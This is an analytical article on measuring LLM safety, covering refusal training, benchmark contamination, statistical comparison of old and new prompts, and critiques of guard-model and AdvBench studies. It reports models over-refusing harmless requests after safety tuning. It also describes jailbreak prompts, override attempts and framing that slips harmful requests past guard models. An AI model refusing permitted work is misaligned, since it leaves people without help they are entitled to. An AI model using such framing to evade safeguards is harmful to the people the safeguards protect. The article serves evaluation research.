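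More prompts didn't necessarily help much either. When the team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset, a random 1,000 examples gave an average safety rate of 67.1%, and all 40,000 gave 70.6%. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that 1,000 carefully written examples made a model of this size about as safe as a competing set of 15,000.

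A possible explanation is that models already recognise much of the harm and need only a little training to refuse. *HARC* finds separate internal patterns for harmfulness and refusal in five model families, and describes its method as strengthening existing recognition. If that's right, a few hundred public prompts could produce real category generalization. The tested models had already been instruction-tuned, though, so some of that recognition may come from earlier safety training.

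The transfer has limits. As a baseline, the HARC team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals of harmful prompts mixed with ordinary harmless conversations, and checked that the harmful prompts did not overlap with the tests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the average score across four kinds of disguised request fell from 0.430 to 0.157, but the score for requests disguised as code rose from 0.350 to 0.455.

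*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found a similar gap when it tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, on different parts of the WildJailbreak dataset. After training on plainly worded prompts alone, the model still fulfilled 57.5% of disguised harmful requests, so learning to refuse a plain request doesn't ensure that a model will refuse a disguised one. When the training also included disguised prompts, the model fulfilled 1.7%. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so this lower figure partly reflects training on that style of disguise.

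### The cost in false refusals

The same tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *R1-ACT* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 66.8% of harmless prompts after tuning on STAR-1, compared with 98.4% after tuning on 1,000 SafeChain examples. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a false-refusal rate of 29.3% for a STAR-1-tuned model of the same size.

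*STAR-S* (2026) found that STAR-1 raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts much less in a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, from 10.4% to 14.4%. The studies counted refusals differently, which may explain part of the contrast.

STAR-1 itself reports this problem. The paper describes writing harmless lookalikes for the harmful prompts and adding the 915 that passed a quality check to the training data. Across two models, the score for answering harmless prompts rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Some of the original safety score may therefore have come from indiscriminate refusal.

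False refusals can increase without any visible change on AdvBench. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety sets of four sizes. When the training responses consisted only of a statement of refusal, the results were:

| Safety examples in training | AdvBench prompts fulfilled | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% |
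| 2,048 | 1% | 16% |

These four models look almost the same when judged by AdvBench alone. The form of the training responses mattered far more than the number of examples. When the responses explained what was wrong with the request instead of stating a refusal, the models trained on 256 to 1,024 examples still fulfilled only 2–3% of AdvBench's prompts and answered 71–75% of the harmless prompts.

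In the extreme case, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 23,063 examples with refusal-only responses. The resulting "refusal-machine", as they call it, fulfilled none of the StrongREJECT prompts and refused all of XSTest's harmful ones, but it also refused 98% of XSTest's harmless ones. Their overlap check had found no shared sequences with StrongREJECT, so a model can have a clean check and a perfect refusal score but almost no ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they used their full method, which adds reinforcement learning, on the larger Qwen-3-8B, it refused 36.1% of the harmless prompts, and 32.0% after they added a penalty for false refusals.

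But refusal training doesn't always have this result. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model to give one fixed refusal to harmful requests. The model then refused 76.0% of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts and only 9.2% of its 250 harmless ones. The harmless prompts use much the same vocabulary as the harmful ones, so a model that reacted only to alarming words would have refused both groups at similar rates.

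The harmless prompts included in safety training greatly affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained only on the harmful part of WildJailbreak refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.6% when training included such lookalikes. Including ordinary conversations may not be enough to prevent false refusals. HARC's fine-tuned baseline included them, but its false refusals on XSTest still rose from 10.9% to 23.9%. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's responses to harmless prompts reduced false refusals to 6.5%, but also made the model less resistant to disguised harmful requests.

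A high false-refusal rate is a sign of poorly balanced tuning, but it is not by itself evidence that the model was trained on a particular benchmark.

### Models trained on the test itself

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated six small language models by fine-tuning them on the public test items of HELM-lite, a collection of ten tests of knowledge, translation, mathematics and other abilities. Each model had fewer than 250 million parameters. In one design, they trained each model on nine tests and held out the tenth.

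The small models beat much larger ones on the tests they were trained on. A version of BART with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the leaderboard. It also beat the leaders on the other eight tests it was trained on. T5-small averaged 87.9% on the tests it was trained on and scored 5.3% on the one it wasn't.

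Accidental exposure would be much weaker than this. Some models were trained on the test items 50 or 100 times, whereas a public prompt might appear only once or twice in a large training set. Hasan and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently, and did not assess HELM's measures of toxicity or bias.

The result also applies only partly to refusal tests, where a memorized refusal is still correct on new harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues' refusal-only model is the closest equivalent, and it failed only on harmless requests. If such a model had trained on AdvBench, it would refuse old and new harmful prompts alike, so its old–new gap would be close to zero.

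## How to compare old and new prompts fairly

A higher refusal rate on old prompts than on new ones is evidence of exposure only if a model trained on neither set would refuse both equally often. It often wouldn't, because old and new prompts tend to differ in more than age. People writing test prompts today know that current models refuse most blunt commands, so they will probably write subtler ones. Models may then refuse fewer of the new prompts even if they never trained on the old ones. A fair comparison uses old and new prompts that differ only in how likely the model is to have trained on them.

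### Matching the prompts

Old and new prompts should match in harm category, severity, directness (how openly the request states its purpose), length and sentence form. The same judge should label the responses to both. The table compares four possible new prompts with an invented old one, "Write a fake job reference for someone who was fired."

| New prompt | Match with the old prompt |
|---|---|
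| Write a fake landlord reference for someone who was evicted. | Good |
| Write a false job reference for a person who got fired. | Too close: training on the old prompt would probably cover this paraphrase |
| Write a fake surgical licence for someone who failed medical school. | More severe |
| My landlord evicted me last year. Could you draft the letter he should have written? | Less direct, longer, and a question |

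A difference in format can look like a large exposure effect. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice set. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 39 percentage points higher on GSM8k than its MathQA score predicted. They suspect the gap was largely due to format, because a model can work through a GSM8k problem in writing but must answer a MathQA problem with a single token.

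New prompts should also go through the same selection as the old ones. TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, excludes many draft questions because a version of GPT-3 answered them correctly. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) could not repeat this filtering when they wrote matching questions for *Benchmark Inflation*, because that version of GPT-3 was no longer available. They therefore matched only the unfiltered part of TruthfulQA. Safety researchers face the same problem with any old set whose prompts were chosen because a particular model refused them.

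To build a matched set, a team can draw old prompts at random from one category and write one new prompt for each. Haimes and colleagues recommend this method, and advise writers to stay close to the original's topic and sentence structure without copying it. They also warn against mentioning anything that happened after the original came out. Raters then score the severity and directness of all the prompts in shuffled order, without dates or source labels, and the team drops pairs whose scores differ. Both steps should happen before any tested model responds, because otherwise the team could, even unintentionally, keep the pairs that produce the gap it expects.

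The people who label the responses should not know which prompts are old. An automated judge, such as a guard model, may label responses to the old prompts more accurately if it was trained on those prompts, even when it judges both sets. Comparing its labels with human labels on a sample from each set would reveal any difference in accuracy.

### Two precedents from capability testing

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 unpublished problems built to match GSM8k. Writers saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty, estimated from the number of steps in the solution, and wrote a new one with the same number. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. The team then dropped problems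 until the sizes of the answers in the two sets were as similar as possible.

The team then checked whether people could tell the sets apart. Annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, and were rewarded for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing, so any visible difference was small. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. People also solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8k ones in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07), and two models that predate GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

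Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Exposure to the test items probably doesn't fully explain the drops. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign that it had memorized GSM8k's text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training process may have leaked information about the correct reasoning. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed almost no drop.

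Haimes and colleagues set a stricter standard with what they call a retro-holdout. This is a new test set that resembles a public one so closely that it could have been a part its authors held back. A candidate set must pass four tests, and theirs, which covers TruthfulQA's questions on misconceptions, passed all of them:

- Models from before the public set's release must score about the same on both sets. Three such models differed by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points.
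- Numerical measures of meaning must not show that one set is more internally similar than random mixing would produce.
- A small language model that the team trains to tell the sets apart must do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- People must be unable to pick the new item out of three. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

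Of the 20 models they then tested, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues conclude that any statistically significant gap must come from the public test's influence. That is too strong, because the two sets of questions could pass the tests of similarity and still differ. With 230 trials, the human check would more often than not have missed a true ability to pick out the new item 38% of the time. The difficulty estimates for two of the three older models had margins of 7.4 and 8.0 points, nearly as large as Mistral 7B's gap.

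Human checks can also miss differences that software finds. The classifier trained by Haimes and colleagues could tell 50 published GSM1k problems from GSM8k problems slightly but significantly better than chance. A tested model could respond to the same differences, though this result doesn't mean the new problems were harder.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

Even careful matching may leave one set easier to refuse, so testers need to estimate that difference. Let R be a model's actual refusal rate, and R₀ the rate it would have had without exposure to the old prompts. The exposure effect, E, and the difference in difficulty, D, are

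E = R(old) − R₀(old)

D = R₀(old) − R₀(new)

If training on the old prompts did not change how the model responds to the new ones, R(new) equals R₀(new), and therefore

old–new gap = R(old) − R(new) = E + D

The gap alone can't separate E from D, because nobody observes how the exposed model would have behaved without exposure. A control model that has never trained on the old prompts can help. Its E is zero, so its gap consists only of D. Subtracting the control's gap from the exposed model's gap gives

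gap(exposed) − gap(control) = E + [D(exposed) − D(control)]

If the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, the bracket is zero and only E remains. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with US states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The change in insurance coverage in those states minus the change in the other states estimates the effect of the expansion. This works only if coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the expansion, an assumption known as parallel trends.

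Suppose that two models have these refusal rates:

| Model | Old prompts | New prompts | Old–new gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Control | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The estimated exposure effect is 12 − 10 = 2 percentage points. Without the control, a tester might have blamed exposure for all 12.

The method also assumes that exposure did not change how often the model refuses the new prompts. Refusal training often violates this assumption, since a model trained on old fraud prompts may also learn to refuse new ones. If exposure raises refusals of new prompts by S points, the method estimates E − S. That difference is still the right one for judging whether the old score overstates safety on new requests, but it does not measure everything the model learned from the old prompts. An estimate of zero can mean that training on the old prompts had no effect, or that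 its effect carried over fully to the new ones.

A suitable control is hard to find. The safest choice is a model whose training ended before the old prompts were published, but such models may be too weak or too cautious to reveal a difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare the problem to giving a schoolchild two mathematics tests, one of which includes university questions. The child may score the same on both because the harder questions in each are out of reach. In refusal testing, the control's score can also be too close to the maximum for an easier set to score much higher, as with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 99.4% of AdvBench's prompts.

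Researchers with an open model can train one copy on a random half of the old prompts and, as a control, another copy on none. The unused half then serves as the new set. Because the split is random, the two halves don't differ systematically in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues used a similar split to measure the true effect of training on test items. This experiment shows how much exposure can matter, but not whether a particular company's model was exposed.

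### Scores near 100%

The 2-point estimate depends on measuring the difference in difficulty in percentage points. Another common choice is log-odds. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals for each failure, so a 96% refusal rate has odds of 96/4, or 24. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The two gaps become

Exposed: ln(24) − ln(5.25) = 1.52

Control: ln(4) − ln(2.33) = 0.54

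On this scale, the estimate is 1.52 − 0.54 = 0.98, which means exposure multiplied the model's odds of refusing an old prompt by 2.67 (the odds ratio). That sounds much more serious than an increase of 2 percentage points.

The two results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how the exposed model would have behaved without exposure. The table adds two other assumptions a tester could reasonably make.

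| What the two models have in common | Exposed model's expected refusal rate on old prompts without exposure | Exposure effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same difference in percentage points | 94.0% | 2.0 points |
| Same ratio of odds | 90.0% | 6.0 points |
| Same ratio of refusal rates | 96.0% | None |
| Same ratio of failure rates | 89.3% | 6.7 points |

We can't tell from the four observed refusal rates which assumption is right. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that choosing wrongly between percentage points and log-odds causes an error equal to the difference between the two expected rates. Here the error would be 4 percentage points, twice the original estimate.

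The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters most near 100%, where many models' scores on old prompts lie. Suppose another exposed model refuses 99% of the old prompts and 97% of the new ones. Subtracting the control's 10-point gap from this model's 2-point gap gives −8 points, which would mean that exposure made the model refuse less. But this result implies that the model would have refused 107% of the old prompts without exposure, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is +0.58. A small gap between two very high scores is therefore weak evidence against an exposure effect.

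Psychologists have faced a similar problem when studying why people judge repeated statements as more true than new ones. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed data from two earlier studies. In percentage points, repetition usually had less effect on very plausible or implausible statements than on ambiguous ones. On a probit scale, which stretches the extremes much as log-odds do, the effect could be the same for all statements. With their illustrative values, repetition would raise agreement from 50% to 79%, but only from 95% to 99%.

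Log-odds also have a weakness: when refusal rates are close to 100%, they depend on very few failures. If a model fails on one of 100 prompts, its odds of refusal are 99, and a second failure cuts them to 49. With no failures, the odds are infinite. Testers should report the raw counts and estimates on both scales.

Testers can also design the comparison so that the scale matters less. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) find in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the choice of scale doesn't matter if the two groups are alike apart from the treatment, or if nothing would have changed without it. By analogy, testers should look for a control that refuses about as many new prompts as the exposed model does, or match the old and new prompts so closely that the control's gap between them is close to zero. In either case, all four rows of the table would give nearly the same answer.

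Dekoninck and colleagues use many reference models instead of one control, so they don't have to choose a scale. They plot each reference model's scores on the two tests, fit a curve, and use it to predict the tested model's score on the public test. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, so the curve predicts 37% on the public one. The model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. They chose 20 reference models from reputable developers. Some may have been exposed too, which would make the method more likely to miss exposure than to report it falsely. For refusal tests, the curve would need models with a wide range of refusal rates, but few safety-tuned models fulfil many of AdvBench's plain requests.

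### How many prompts the comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a power analysis, which checks whether a test is large enough to detect the difference of interest. Suppose that a model's true refusal rates are 95% on old prompts and 85% on new ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed in each group is about

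n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.95 − 0.85)² = 137

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives about 140. Smaller gaps need many more prompts:

| True refusal rates, old and new | Prompts in each group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | About 50 |
| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |
| 99% and 97% | About 770 |

SORRY-Bench and JailbreakBench have ten harmful prompts per category. If a tester wrote ten matching new prompts and a model refused all ten old ones but only six new ones, the difference would not be statistically significant. If the true refusal rates were 95% on old prompts and 85% on new ones, testing ten prompts per group would produce a significant result less than 1% of the time.

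Difference-in-differences needs still larger samples, because it combines the uncertainty in four refusal rates. In the worked example, 140 prompts in each set would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +14 points around the 2-point estimate. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would take about 360 prompts per set if it is measured in log-odds, and more than 10,000 if it is measured in percentage points. These figures treat the two models' responses as independent. If both models tend to fail on the same prompts, some of the uncertainty cancels out and fewer prompts are needed. Near-duplicate prompts increase the number needed, because they provide less information than separate requests. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test scores, notes that even with a few thousand items, a 2-point difference between models is often too small to distinguish from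 noise.

A practical compromise is to measure the gap in refusal rates between old and new prompts within each category, then average the gaps. Ten old and ten new prompts in each of 44 categories would give 440 per group, enough to detect a moderate average gap without confusing the effect of category with the effect of age. The team should not then single out individual categories, because in 44 separate tests at the 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance even if no gap existed.

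### Telling the three explanations apart

A reliable exposure estimate still does not show what a model learned from the old prompts. For that, testers need several kinds of prompt, since item memorization, cue learning and category generalization predict different responses to them:

| Prompts | Item memorization | Cue learning | Category generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of training prompts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
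| Paraphrases | Refuses only very close ones | Refuses if the alarming words or sentence pattern remain | Refuses |
| Fresh prompts in the same category | Refuses no more than before exposure | Refuses those with familiar cues | Refuses |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

Close matching makes cue learning harder to detect. If the new prompts are blunt commands like AdvBench's, a model that reacts to blunt commands will refuse both old and new prompts, with almost no difference in refusal rates. A tester could mistake this for category generalization. The matched set therefore also needs fresh harmful prompts without the usual cues and harmless prompts with them. If the model refuses fewer of the harmful prompts without cues, that would suggest cue learning. But those prompts may also be harder to recognise as harmful, so the control model should answer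 them too.

Paraphrases are a weak test for memorization when exposure is light. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on GSM8k problems, then estimated the resulting score inflation by comparison with either paraphrases or new problems. Among models that the paraphrase check detected, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new problems as with paraphrases, so much of the unfair advantage carried over to the paraphrases. Most of the models that the check did not detect had trained on reworded problems or had gone through the data only once, as might happen with accidental exposure.

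A team that tries many paraphrases and reports only the ones that cause failures can make any model look as though it had memorized the test. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding how to alter the items before scoring any, then reporting the original and altered scores with margins of error. They treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model is familiar with the pattern.

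### Giving every model the same tuning first

Another approach is to make all models equally familiar with the type of test before comparing them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied training that uses knowledge of a test's task, though not necessarily its items. They tested 56 models before chat training. With equal pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k.

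They then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. To check the method, the team gave older models this kind of training and compared them with the same models without it. The trained versions had a similar lead, which disappeared when both groups were trained further.

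Test results after tuning depend on the tuning data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. After training on that example, the model answers each test question several times, and further training rewards its most frequent answer. This method would work poorly on a refusal test because it would push a model that usually complies towards complying every time.

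A more basic problem with equal tuning as a safety test is that it changes the behaviour being tested. In mathematics, tuning may reveal an ability that the model already had but did not show in an unfamiliar format, whereas a safety test should measure whether the model refuses harmful requests as released. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples brought one model close to a perfect score on StrongREJECT. If every model had such training before the test, safe and unsafe models could all score near 100%, and some might start refusing harmless requests. Equal tuning could still help researchers compare how easily open models learn to refuse, but it could not show whether a released model's high score came from exposure. Outsiders also cannot usually retrain a closed model in this way.

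## Two studies that found lower safety on new prompts

Richard Young tested guard models and Adrian Wedd tested chat models, each using both public prompts and new prompts of their own. Both found much lower safety on the new prompts and suggest that training on public prompts may explain the drop. But in both studies the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, so a large drop alone does not show that exposure caused it.

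### Young's test of guard models

Companies often use a guard model to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Each guard labelled every prompt once and was scored correct if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

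The table gives Young's results for nine of the guards. The last column is an estimate of the drop on harmful prompts alone, calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Published drop, in points | Estimated drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
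| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts but came fifth on the new ones. Young writes that all ten guards got worse, but the comparison omits the tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard. That guard caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall, so it had little room to get worse.

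### Harmless prompts in the public group

Young lists five sources: 145 new prompts, 200 from JailbreakBench, 500 from TrustAIRLab's collection of real jailbreaks (prompts people write to get around a model's safeguards), 200 from another jailbreak dataset, and 500 ordinary conversations from OpenAssistant. These add up to 1,545, but the stated total is 1,445. The harmful prompts match Young's count of 935, while the harmless ones add up to 610 instead of the stated 510. The 100 prompts missing from the total may be JailbreakBench's harmless requests, because a later table includes only 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

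If so, the public group contained 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new group contained 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, an apparent drop of about 32 points, even though it detected no harmful prompts in either group.

LlamaGuard-3-8B came close to doing this, allowing 97.3% of harmless prompts and catching 21.8% of harmful ones. Young reports each guard's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts, so subtracting its correct answers on the new prompts gives its accuracy on the public ones. The result is a range because Young does not report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard labelled correctly. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the published drop of 26.2 points becomes a change between a 3-point drop and a 6-point improvement.

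The large drops for the three most accurate guards remain after this correction. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones. The margin of error for a group of 145 prompts is about 8 points, so the difference is also too large to be due to chance.

### The style of Young's new prompts

More than half of the harmful new prompts sound like ordinary professional requests, with 47 about research and 28 about business. JailbreakBench's requests usually name the offence. One new prompt instead includes a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to something), which a trainee in computer security might also ask. Young reports that annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels for the new prompts, but it may still be reasonable for a guard to allow such a question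 based on the text alone.

Young attributes the drop to this difference in style, arguing that guards can match the explicit wording of public prompts but need to understand the meaning of the new ones. This explanation describes cue learning, and it would apply even to a guard that had not trained on any of the public prompts in the test, provided it had trained on others with similar wording.

Young's breakdown by category supports this account. It covers 105 of the new prompts, in five categories. The guards got 77% of the research prompts wrong and 97% of the business prompts, and their error rates in the other three categories were between 84% and 89%. The remaining 40 new prompts include ten openly dangerous requests, ten direct attempts to override a guard's instructions, ten about mental health crises and ten harmless ones. Young gives no results for these 40, but the other figures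 allow an estimate:

- Nine guards labelled 145 new prompts each, which makes 1,305 labels. About 477 were correct.
- The five reported categories account for 945 of those labels, of which about 145 were correct.
- That leaves about 332 correct labels out of 360 for the other 40 prompts, or 92%.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that both tables cover the same nine guards, and Young's tables disagree in places. One has 500 TrustAIRLab prompts and another has 401. If the tables cover different sets of nine guards, the figure could be closer to 75%. Either way, the guards seem to have handled most of these 40 prompts correctly, even though the prompts were as new as the rest. Their style would explain this result much better than their age.

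Results on the public prompts support the same conclusion. The guards got 57% of the TrustAIRLab jailbreaks wrong and 55% of those from the other jailbreak dataset, compared with 9–28% across JailbreakBench's categories. People began sharing the TrustAIRLab jailbreaks in 2022 and 2023, before JailbreakBench existed, so the guards' developers had more time to train on them. Chat models also fail on some public prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports a pass rate of 0.67 for HarmBench on the HELM Safety leaderboard, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the leaderboard's saturated datasets.

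In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's scores for its own guard also vary widely between public benchmarks. In its stricter mode, the 8-billion-parameter version had F1 scores from 68.8 to 100.0 across seven sets of English prompts. Since a guard's scores can differ by 31 points between public sets, a large difference between a public set and a new one isn't by itself a sign of exposure. Framing can also get harmful requests past both guards and chat models. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 568 persuasively framed harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 and a second detector had both classified as safe.

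### What Young's results say about exposure

Young did not examine any guard's training data. Young writes in the abstract that benchmark scores may be misleading because of contamination, but concedes in the limitations section that the study can't prove this. Young lists a change in the type of prompt, overfitting to a style and real differences in ability as other possible causes, and also acknowledges possibly favouring types of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

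In another experiment, Young gave five of the guards seven different sets of instructions for the labelling task. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Young took this to suggest that the guard had learned general safety concepts, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier conclusion. But the experiment changed only the instructions, not the harmful prompts, so it does not test how well the guard handles unfamiliar requests.

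*GuardNet* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell which prompts are new to a guard classifier. It reports that one commercial classifier scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but did worse on JailbreakBench's 200 prompts, which it describes as unseen by every classifier in the comparison. Young, however, treats these prompts as public. JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests also share topics, so a classifier may do badly on it simply because they are hard to tell apart.

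Young's study shows that some leading guards generalize poorly from public prompts to harmful requests that sound like ordinary work. This matters to anyone who relies on them, whatever the cause. The guard with the smallest drop is not necessarily the safest. Young recommends considering Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small drop, but that guard caught only half of the harmful prompts and mislabelled 34% of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of labelling it.

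### Wedd's comparison of AdvBench with new robotics prompts

*Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You* (Wedd, 2026), a self-published preprint, compares the first 60 prompts in AdvBench with 60 new ones. Wedd wrote the new prompts in March 2026 and kept them private, so models released before then cannot have trained on them. They are longer, indirect requests about robots and other machines, in six groups of ten. Automatic scoring counted a response as compliance if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Some calls to the models failed, and two models returned responses to only 30 AdvBench prompts.

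| Model | AdvBench prompts fulfilled | New prompts fulfilled | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 59 (15.3%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 83.1 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 52 of 59 (88.1%) | 51.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 33.3 |

Wedd expected every model to do worse on the new prompts because they are harder to recognise as harmful, and uses Nemotron's gap to measure that extra difficulty. Qwen3-8B's gap is 49.7 points larger, and Wedd concludes that difficulty alone can't explain the excess. Wedd thinks Alibaba most likely trained Qwen3-8B on AdvBench's prompts or datasets derived from them.

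The excess is too large to be chance, since even with these small samples its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27 to 73 points. But Wedd's calculation is a difference-in-differences comparison with Nemotron as the control, so it measures exposure only if Nemotron was unexposed and the new prompts were harder by the same amount for both models.

Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on the new prompts was 21.7 percentage points lower than Nemotron's. Under the second assumption in Wedd's calculation, the gap would have been the same on AdvBench's prompts if Qwen3-8B had not been exposed to them. Nemotron refused 56.7% of those prompts, so the expected rate for an unexposed Qwen3-8B is 35%. If the gap is instead held constant in log-odds, the expected rate is only 7%.

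Those rates are hard to believe for a safety-tuned chat model answering blunt requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training ended before AdvBench was public, refused 99.4% of AdvBench prompts. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B's safety tuning covered plain harmful requests well and harmful robot instructions badly. The model would then refuse most AdvBench prompts and almost none of the new ones, even if AdvBench had never been in its training data.

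### Nemotron as a control

There is also no evidence that Nemotron was unexposed. AdvBench had been public for more than two years when NVIDIA released the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a larger version, describes the larger model's safety-tuning data as an advance on the smaller model's, so the smaller one presumably had safety tuning too. If the smaller model was trained on AdvBench, exposure explains part of its gap, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of exposure on Qwen3-8B.

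The excess also depends on which model is the control. With Arcee's Trinity, it falls from 49.7 to about 32 points. But Wedd gives two figures for the share of new prompts that Trinity fulfilled, 88.1% in the main comparison and 56.7% in a table that compares the models on those prompts alone, and doesn't explain the difference. With the lower figure, Trinity's own gap shrinks to 20 points, which could be chance in samples this small, and Qwen3-8B's excess over Trinity grows to about 63 points.

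The gap between Nemotron's safety on AdvBench and on new prompts also depends on which new prompts are used. In a companion report, Failure First, the project behind Wedd's preprint, tested Nemotron on 15 other new prompts, and it fulfilled none of them. Nemotron was 43 points safer on that set than on AdvBench, but 33 points less safe on the robotics prompts than on AdvBench. Failure First warns that the 15-prompt set is too small and too different for a direct comparison. Still, the two results show that Nemotron's gap does not measure how much harder new prompts are to refuse in general.

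### Wedd's replies to three objections

Wedd considers three other explanations for Qwen3-8B's result. The first is that the new prompts are about robots, and Alibaba may have concentrated its safety tuning on more common kinds of harm. Wedd finds this partly plausible but replies that the scenarios involve clear physical danger, which a well-aligned model should refuse to help with in any setting. That is a fair safety standard, and failing it is a real weakness. But a model can fail on robotics whether or not it trained on AdvBench, so the reply doesn't help decide between narrow safety tuning and prior exposure.

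The new prompts are also longer and more detailed. Wedd accepts that this could raise compliance in general, but points out that the difference in length was the same for Nemotron, which had a much smaller gap. But the two models may react to length differently. An 8-billion-parameter model might be more likely than a 30-billion-parameter one to miss the harm in a long scenario. Wedd makes a similar argument about subject matter, so both replies depend on Nemotron being a good control.

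Wedd convincingly answers the last objection, that Qwen3-8B may be too weak a model to behave safely at all. The model refused 84.7% of AdvBench's prompts, so it clearly had some safety training. The open question is why that training did not carry over to the new prompts.

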